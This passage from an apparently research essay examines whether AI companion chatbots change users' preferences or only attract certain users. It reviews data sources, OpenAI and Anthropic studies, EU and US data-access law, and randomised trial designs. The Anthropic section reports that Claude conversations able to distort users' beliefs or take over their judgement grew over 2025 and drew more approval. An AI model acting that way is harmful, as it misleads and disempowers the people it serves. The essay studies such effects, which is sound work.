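Researchers can use surveys to ask about loneliness, breakups and life before the app, and to reach people who have quit. But surveys miss people who don't join survey panels or who later leave them, and most of the original Character.AI participants had left the panel by the second survey. That study included only English-speaking adults in the United States, so it missed the teenagers who were prominent in the platform's Discord community. If researchers change their questions between surveys, users can also appear to have changed when they haven't. In the first Character.AI survey, participants gave one main reason for using chatbots, while in the second they rated several reasons, so the answers aren't directly comparable.

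Donated chats show what people wrote and when. A chat history can begin long before the study, which lets researchers observe past changes in someone they have just recruited. But people with embarrassing conversations may refuse to share them, and people who have deleted their accounts may have nothing to share. In the earlier Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues, only 21 per cent of participants donated chats, even for extra payment. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of donated transcripts by Chowdhury and Garimella that found emotional engagement growing over time, but this may not be true of people who stopped using the chatbot.

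Public posts cover years of use and include complaints from people who are leaving, but they miss users who don't post. Dai and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and call its posters a "highly-imperfect proxy" for all ChatGPT users. They also excluded deleted posts, which may include confessions people later regretted.

With browser tracking, volunteers install software that records which sites they visit. The data can show someone moving from one companion to a competitor, which neither company could see from its own records. But it excludes people who refuse to install the software, and it doesn't include conversations in phone apps.

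None of these substitutes shows which experimental group the company put a user in. If two donors received very different replies on the same day, an outsider couldn't tell whether the company had randomly assigned them to different models or they had chosen different settings.

### What OpenAI found in its own records

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, had access to many of the records that outsiders lack. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, they studied users of Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for talking to ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of these users with "power users", who had ranked among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Once someone qualified, they stayed in the power user group for the rest of the study.

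The researchers used a language model to label conversations for signs of loneliness, dependence, affection and other emotional content. Each label described either the user's messages or ChatGPT's, for example whether ChatGPT called the user "honey". The model produced about 36 million labels from more than 3 million conversations. Nobody read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the labels, linked to each user's internal code.

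A short pop-up survey drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 from power users. Power users were slightly more likely than the random sample to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. Emotional conversations were concentrated among a few people. Most power users rarely or never showed most of the signs of emotional conversation, but a small number showed some of them in more than half of their conversations.

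For up to three months, Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English. For each person with at least 14 days of use, they calculated the daily share of conversations that showed a particular sign, such as pet names, and fitted a straight line to those shares. If the share rose steadily from 10 to 40 per cent over 60 days, for example, the slope would be half a percentage point a day. For most people the share stayed flat or fell, but for a small group it rose.

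An existing user's trend over time is much better evidence of within-user change than a platform-wide average, because newcomers can't affect it. But Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the increases came from the model's behaviour or from outside causes such as life events. ChatGPT's records also lacked basic facts about users, including gender and previous experience with AI.

How people entered the study could also have affected the slopes. Someone might have qualified as a power user during an unusually lonely week, and their conversations would have tended to become less emotional afterward even if ChatGPT had no effect. The 14-day minimum excluded people who soon lost interest. If OpenAI had made the voice model more affectionate, the labels for ChatGPT's own messages could also have become more frequent without any change in users.

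The survey didn't fill many of the gaps either. It appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although Advanced Voice Mode had launched on phones first. Only about 400 people had both a survey response and enough conversations in English for the researchers to compare their answers with conversation labels.

More logs would not have solved the main problem. A complete log contains every word a woman said to ChatGPT, but it may not show that her husband moved out, and it can't show how she would have talked to a more formal voice. Phang and colleagues turned to the four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues partly for this reason, and partly because they believed users should consent before taking part in experiments on their emotional well-being.

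### Why risky conversations with Claude became more common

Researchers at Anthropic met a similar difficulty with Claude, the company's general assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over important personal decisions. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of the conversations.

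To study trends, Sharma and colleagues had to switch to conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary ones. They sampled more than 500,000 from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but remained below 10 per cent.

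A change in the subjects people discussed can't explain the whole increase. The subjects with the highest risk did become more common, but the risk also rose within those subjects.

Signs that users were vulnerable, such as acute distress, also became more common. Sharma and colleagues thought it unlikely that people's lives had become so much harder in a year. Users might have become more willing to talk about their problems, or more of the people giving ratings might have been vulnerable. They couldn't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

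Better models could change the mix of rated conversations even if nobody's behaviour changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, including 400 complaints about basic mistakes and 30 conversations with disempowerment potential. A new model makes fewer mistakes, so 300 of the complaints disappear. The 30 conversations then make up 4.3 per cent of the remaining 700, up from 3 per cent.

The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. But it developed over several months, so Sharma and colleagues doubt that the releases fully explain it. They also point out that a new model can change who uses Claude, who gives ratings and how people behave. They think the increase probably had several causes.

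Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, which they attribute to privacy restrictions. Linking conversations by user would have let them check whether the risk rose among people who gave ratings both before and after May. That would have removed the effect of new raters, but not shown whether the new models had changed the existing raters, because people might have come to trust AI more in general over the same months.

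Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than average. On a companion platform, possible harm could therefore rise along with approval, and the company would not see it without looking for it.

### What the law lets outsiders see

In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data from some large platforms. The data must be for studies of systemic risks, which include serious harm to mental well-being. This route opened in October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. A separate provision covers public data, which would not include private chats.

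The duty applies only to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, so most specialist companion apps are probably too small. They may also fall outside the Act's definition of an online platform, which is a service that stores its users' information and spreads it to the public, because conversations with a chatbot are private. Researchers have a better case for requesting data from Instagram and Snapchat, which are designated platforms that contain companion chatbots, but it is less clear that the duty covers the chats themselves.

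California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires much less. As enacted in 2025, it obliges companies to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. Each report must include the number of times the company referred users to crisis services in the previous year and its procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts, but must not include personal information about users. If a company's referrals rose from 10,000 to 15,000, researchers could not tell from the report whether users were more distressed, there were more of them, or detection had improved.

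Other states have concentrated on what chatbots may do. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reports that more than 35 states have introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots, and at least seven have enacted rules on how chatbots interact with minors. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and recommends more transparency. But rules about what a chatbot may say to a child don't give researchers any of the five records.

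The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may learn more from the orders it sent to seven companies in September 2025, under its power to conduct broad studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose (FTC, 2025). Besides the monthly usage figures described earlier, it asked for research on harm and on anything that affects how often or how long people chat. This includes A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions to different users, usually at random. The companies must describe each study's participants, methods and findings. They must also explain how long they keep data after someone deletes an account, which would show whether anyone could still study the people who left.

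The FTC's order asks companies for research they already have, not for new analyses of linked user records, so even full answers would leave gaps. If a company tested only whether a warmer model increased use, the FTC won't learn whether the model also changed people's tastes. The agency will also publish confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so readers may not learn which company's model had which effect.

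FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex in June 2026 that data was already arriving and that he expected to publish the report "sometime next year". He said such studies usually take about five years. The FTC appears not to have published any results by early December 2026. The subpoenas described in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* are part of a separate investigation.

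### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons not to share users' companion chats with outside researchers. People tell chatbots about affairs, illnesses and suicidal thoughts, and they often mention friends or relatives who never agreed to take part in research. Removing names may not be enough, because a user's job, town and medical history can together identify them.

But researchers could do a lot without reading any conversations. Joining dates, model versions and departures reveal much less about users than conversations do, although an unusual combination could still identify someone. When researchers need to know what people talked about, the company can label the conversations automatically, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and release only the labels. Outsiders would still have to check the labels for errors, which they could do using chats donated by volunteers.

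A secure data room offers further protection. Approved researchers analyse the records on a controlled computer system and can't download them. Someone checks the results before they leave the system and might block any figure based on fewer than ten people. The EU's rules for vetted researchers allow for this kind of secure environment.

Another problem is trade secrets, because competitors could learn which features keep people talking from a list of experiments and their effects on retention. A company could hide these details by calling its models "version A" and "version B". Researchers could then discover that version B made people more attached, but not that it used more endearments, which is what another company or a regulator would need to know. An independent body could keep a record of what each label means and release the relevant details. Under Article 40, a platform can object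 to a request that would expose trade secrets, but it has to propose another way to provide the data.

Researchers in a data room would still depend on the company to supply complete records, and the company could leave out experiments that reflected badly on it. A full register of experiments, with start dates and the number of users assigned to each version, would make omissions easier to spot.

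A data room also cannot supply facts that nobody recorded, such as how lonely people are after they stop using the app. Researchers could find out by recruiting active users, asking permission to link their survey answers to the company's records, and continuing to survey them after they leave. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, but researchers could at least use the company's records to compare how the two groups had used the app before then.

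## Study designs that would separate the two explanations

Random assignment can provide an estimate of how the same people would have turned out with a different model, which even complete records and surveys of former users would not show. Four designs would use it to study people who want a companion or already have one.

Two extreme cases help explain the designs. Under pure selection, the model changes nobody's taste, but people who dislike it stay away or leave. Under pure influence, the model people use changes their taste, and taste doesn't affect who joins or leaves. The truth is probably a mixture, and the designs would help estimate the size of each effect.

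In all four designs, researchers need to follow everyone they assigned, including people who leave the platform. When the outcome is taste, everyone should also rate the same stored replies, as in the fixed-reply test, so that researchers don't mistake an improvement in the chatbot for a change in its users.

### Switching models after three months

Suppose a company randomly gives new users a warm or a plain version of its companion. After three months, it moves a random half of each group to the other version. A month later, everyone rates the same affectionate replies from 0 to 100. If the warm version had made people fonder of affection, the averages might look like this:

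| | Now using the warm version | Now using the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| **Started with the warm version** | 57 | 54 |
| **Started with the plain version** | 52 | 50 |

People who started with the warm version score higher than those who started with the plain one, by 4 points among current users of the plain version and by 5 points among current users of the warm version. The people in each comparison now use the same version and have been users for about as long, so apart from chance, the gap must come from the first three months.

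Under pure selection, all four groups would have the same average, as long as people who had left also gave ratings.

The gap could also disappear after the switch even though the model had influenced people. If everyone now using the warm version scored 57 and everyone now using the plain version scored 50, the current model would be shaping taste, but the effect would wear off within a month. Researchers should repeat the ratings for several months, which would also help them distinguish a lasting change in taste from a brief reaction to losing a familiar companion.

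Google has used a simpler version of this design to study whether people learn to ignore search ads (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). Two groups saw different ads, usually for about three months, and then both got the same treatment. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked came from what they had seen before. The company found strong long-term effects on smartphones and cut the number of ads in its mobile interface by about half over two years.

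Hohnhold and colleagues measured whole groups, using browser cookies to track who was in each. If poor ads had driven some people away, selection could have caused part of the remaining difference. They doubt that this kind of flaw explains their results, because ad quality reliably predicted how clicking would change. A companion trial would need to follow each person to rule out selection.

Companies also switch versions back and forth to learn which one works better while it is in use. The earlier version's lingering influence can distort that comparison, so one method in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) discards the data collected soon after each switch. In a study of whether companions change people, those data are some of the most useful because they can show whether a version still influences users after it has been replaced.

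### Keeping some users on a frozen model

A trial of two fixed versions can't show what happens when a company keeps tuning its model on users' feedback. To study that, the company could keep a random group of users on January's model all year while everyone else gets the tuned versions. In December, both groups would rate stored replies from January and December.

If people became fonder of chatbots in general, both groups' ratings would change. If only the group with the tuned models came to prefer December's style, the tuning would be the likely cause. If selection were the whole explanation, the two full groups would rate the stored replies alike, even if the tuned models had kept more enthusiastic users.

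Facebook has maintained a similar comparison group since 2013, as Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. When users join, the company randomly assigns 0.5 per cent of them to see no ads in their news feeds for as long as they use the site. In 2022, the researchers asked 53,083 users whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum. The median amount users required was $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

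The study shows that a company can keep such a group going for nine years. But the survey invited only people who still used Facebook at least monthly, so it missed anyone the ads had driven away. In slides about the experiment, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the two groups had similar tenure and take this as a sign that different rates of departure were not a concern. But different kinds of people could still have stayed in each group for equally long.

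A companion company would also have to keep the frozen group's ratings out of the data used to tune the other models. Otherwise, people who had never used the tuned models would help shape them. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) treats feedback between a model and its own users as part of the effect to measure, and feedback that crosses between groups as a source of bias. Separating the data can slow a model's learning, especially if it serves only a few people, according to *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025). That matters less here because the small group uses the frozen model, which isn't supposed to learn.

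The company couldn't leave dangerous faults in the frozen model for a year, but it could apply the same safety filters to both groups and record when it changed the filters.

### Randomising who gets access

To learn whether having a companion changes people at all, researchers need a comparison group without one. Suppose 4,000 people sign up for a new companion app that can admit only 2,000 at first. A lottery decides who starts now and who waits three months. Recent breakups should be about equally common in both groups, so they can't bias the comparison as they could in the Reddit study of Replika users.

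A waiting-list trial measures the effect of a companion on people who want one. In the earlier example of an app that helped only the 10 per cent of adults who would choose it, such a trial would find their 5-point benefit instead of the slight average harm across all adults.

Researchers can offer a free subscription to a random half of a survey panel, even if the app is already open to everyone and they can't make a control group wait for it. Suppose 30 per cent of the people offered a subscription use the app, compared with 10 per cent of the others, and the group that received the offer is 0.4 points less lonely on average. If the offer affects loneliness only through use of the app, dividing 0.4 by the difference in use, 0.2, gives an estimated benefit of 2 points for people who use the app only because of the offer. The estimate doesn't apply to enthusiasts who would have joined anyway,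 and they may be the people most likely to become attached.

If selection were the only cause, people joining the waiting list might already be lonelier than the public, but those admitted and those still waiting would remain equally lonely. If influence were the only cause, applicants would start out about as lonely as everyone else, and those admitted would differ from those still waiting only after gaining access. Surveying applicants and the public on the same day would therefore measure selection before the app could affect anyone.

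Some people on the waiting list might use a rival app, which would make the effect look smaller. Others might feel worse because they lost the lottery. The comparison also ends once the second group gains access, so a three-month wait can't reveal effects that take a year to appear.

### Paying people to cut down for a while

Heavy users may always have wanted a lot of company from a chatbot, or heavy use may have created some of that desire. Researchers can test this by paying a random group to use the chatbot less for a few weeks, then tracking their use after the payments stop. Users should quickly return to their old level of use if their desire was stable, but stay below it for a while if the desire was partly habit.

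Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. An app on each person's phone recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, a randomly chosen quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from that use, up to $150.

The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments ended, people who had been offered money still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than people who had not. In the following three weeks, the difference was 12 minutes.

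Allcott and colleagues explain this with a "habit stock", s, which builds up from past use. With x as current use and ρ as a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the stock carries over:

s next period = ρ × (s now + x now)

Suppose ρ is 0.5 and someone has long talked to a companion for 60 minutes a day. Her habit stock is then steady at 60, because half of 60 + 60 is 60. A payment cuts her use to 20 minutes, so her stock falls to half of 60 + 20, or 40. When the payment ends, her habit is weaker, so she might talk for only 50 minutes. Her stock then rises to 45, and her use gradually recovers. If past use had no effect on her desire to chat, she would go straight back to 60 minutes.

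A lasting reduction could have other causes. During the three weeks, someone might join a choir and enjoy it, or find that they sleep better without late-night conversations. Researchers could ask about such changes. They should also measure use with software, because self-reports can differ from the records, as they did in the follow-up by Zhao and colleagues.

A payment experiment can show that use creates a habit, but not whether a particular model's warmth causes it. To test that, researchers could randomly assign people to a warm or a plain version, then pay some users of each to cut down. If the warm version creates a stronger habit, an equal reduction in use should have a more lasting effect among its users.

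A quick return to normal use would not rule out influence, because some changes may outlast a short break. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could happen on the social network X. The researchers paid users to spend about seven weeks with either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

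One reason may be that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. But participants had chosen their original feeds, so the two sets of people may also have differed in how easily their opinions changed. The companion trial that switches models after three months avoids this problem because it assigns both the first and second models at random.

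### Following people who leave

Researchers need to be able to contact participants without relying on the app or, as in *Living with AI Companions*, on a recruitment website. A new trial could collect email addresses and phone numbers at the start, with permission to use them after someone deletes the app. It should pay people the same for a survey whether or not they still use the companion.

Allcott and colleagues lost only 5.6 per cent of participants after telling them which group they were in. They held back most of the payment until the end and sent daily reminders to people who missed a survey. Before revealing the groups, they explained that dropping out later could damage the study, and asked people either to leave at that point or to commit to finishing. Asking for this commitment reduces missing data, but it means the results apply to people willing to make it.

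### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 2 points in average approval on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 25. They use the usual 5 per cent significance level and want 80 per cent power, meaning that if the true difference is 2 points, four out of five such trials would detect it. The number of completed cases needed in each arm, or randomly assigned group, is:

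n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 2² = 2,450

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. If researchers can measure only 40 per cent of the people they recruit, slightly more than the 37 per cent in the Character.AI follow-up, they need to recruit 6,125 people for each arm (2,450 ÷ 0.4), or 12,250 for a trial with two arms.

The model-switching trial has four groups, but it doesn't necessarily need twice as many people. If researchers average the gap among people now using the warm version with the gap among people now using the plain one, 1,225 completed cases per group are enough. Detecting a 2-point gap separately for each current model would take 2,450 per group.

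With the same assumptions, a trial with 800 people in each arm would have 80 per cent power only for differences of at least 3.5 points. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, about 800 people used the warm versions and about 800 used the cold ones. If researchers also collect ratings before the trial, and these have a correlation of 0.7 with the final ratings, adjusting for them cuts the number of people needed in each arm to about 1,250.

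Recruiting more people makes up for lost precision, but not for bias. Suppose the warm version raises approval by 2 points among the 40 per cent whom researchers can measure and lowers it by 2 points among the rest. The average effect is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 2, or −0.4 points, but researchers would find an increase of about 2 points even in a very large trial. Spending money on finding the missing people is therefore often better value than recruiting more. If researchers could measure 80 per cent, they would need only about 3,060 recruits in each arm and would have much less missing data.

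### Objections to running these trials

Companies already test different models on their users, as Chai and Meta did, though it may seem wrong to assign someone a companion that could harm them. Collis and colleagues say that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of randomised tests every day. The Facebook users in the group without ads did not know they were in it, and no institutional review board examined the study of that group.

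Such tests are common, but that doesn't make them ethical. Independent researchers can set a higher standard by asking for consent, using only versions already on general release, and stopping if participants do badly. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm and ending a conversation, debriefed them weekly, and at the end of the study gave them information about relationships with AI.

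Researchers shouldn't assign anyone a version of an AI companion that they have good reason to think is dangerous. They could instead pay some of that version's existing users to take a break from it, with support for anyone who finds that distressing. A careful trial would probably also exclude children and people in crisis, so its results might not apply to those at greatest risk.

Many users would notice if their companion suddenly became colder, and their disappointment or their guesses about what the researchers hoped to find could affect their answers. A company could tell everyone at the start that their companion may change, then announce an update to all participants on the same day, including those whose model stays the same. Every group would then share any reaction to the announcement itself. The frozen-model design has less of this problem if people enter the trial when they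 join, because the frozen group never experiences a change.

People may also change their behaviour before an announced change takes effect. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) develops a test for such anticipation, and gives the example of riders and drivers responding early to a coming price change. Allcott and colleagues told participants about the payments three weeks in advance and found that use fell by about 5 minutes a day before the payments began. Most of that fall came early in the three weeks, but people preparing for the payments would more likely have cut down towards the end. The fall may therefore have been chance or a brief reaction to the announcement.

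Users also talk to one another, which could bias the trial. If people with the warm version post affectionate conversations on a forum, people with the plain version may come to want the same thing, and the trial will underestimate the effect. If they feel cheated instead, the trial may overestimate it. Researchers could assign whole groups of friends or communities to the same version, but members of a group tend to be alike, so each additional member provides less information. With 20 people in each group and a correlation of 0.05 between members' scores, the trial would need 1.95 times as many people (1 + 19 × 0.05), which raises the number of completed cases in each arm from 2,450 to about 4,780.

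Some effects may be too slow for any trial to detect. A companion might, for example, change what someone expects from a marriage over ten years. Facebook's group without ads shows that a comparison can last for much of that time, but a companion model frozen for ten years would be so outdated that few people would want it. Hohnhold and colleagues found that changes in people's clicking tended to level off along a predictable curve. Researchers could fit a similar curve to the first months of a companion trial and estimate where the effect would level off. This method would miss a harm that appeared only in the fifth year, so a finding of no effect after three months should count only as evidence about those three months.

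### What outsiders could do

Outside researchers could run the model-switching trial on their own chat service. Kirk and colleagues have already randomly assigned people to versions of an open model for four weeks, and would only have needed to add a model switch and further surveys. The main drawback is that participants would use the researchers' companion instead of one they chose.

Researchers might avoid this by using settings companies already provide. Kirk and colleagues note that major AI companies have begun to let users choose between a warm, friendly tone and a more professional one. Outside researchers could pay existing users to keep a randomly chosen setting for three months, then ask half of them to switch. Gauthier and colleagues did something similar without X's cooperation, and about 85 per cent of participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.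 But the company could still change the underlying model during the trial, and a tone setting might have a weaker effect than a different model.

Outsiders can also offer free subscriptions or pay people to cut down. The software that Allcott and colleagues used to record phone use worked only on Android because Apple's system did not allow it, so a similar study might miss many users. To use a waiting list, researchers must control who gets access, so they would need their own app or a company's help. The frozen-model design depends most on the company. Researchers could freeze an open model themselves, but they would need many regular users to provide enough feedback to tune another one.

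The predictions below assume that researchers measure everyone they assigned, including people who have left.

| Design | What it identifies | Pure selection predicts | Pure influence predicts | Possible without the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Switching models** | The lasting effect of the first model | Ratings of stored replies don't depend on the first model | People who started with the warm version still like affection more after the switch, unless the effect fades quickly | Yes, on the researchers' own service or with tone settings |
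| **Frozen model** | The effect of tuning on feedback | Both groups rate stored replies alike, although different people stay | Only the group with tuned models comes to prefer the newer style | Only on a large service of the researchers' own |
| **Waiting list or invitation** | The effect of access on people who want a companion, or of use on people who join because of an invitation | Joiners differ from the public beforehand, but access changes nothing | Joiners start out like the public, and access then changes them | Invitations, yes; a waiting list only for the researchers' own app |
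| **Temporary payment** | How far recent use creates a habit | Use returns to its old level as soon as payments end | Use stays lower for a while if the influence works through habit | Yes |
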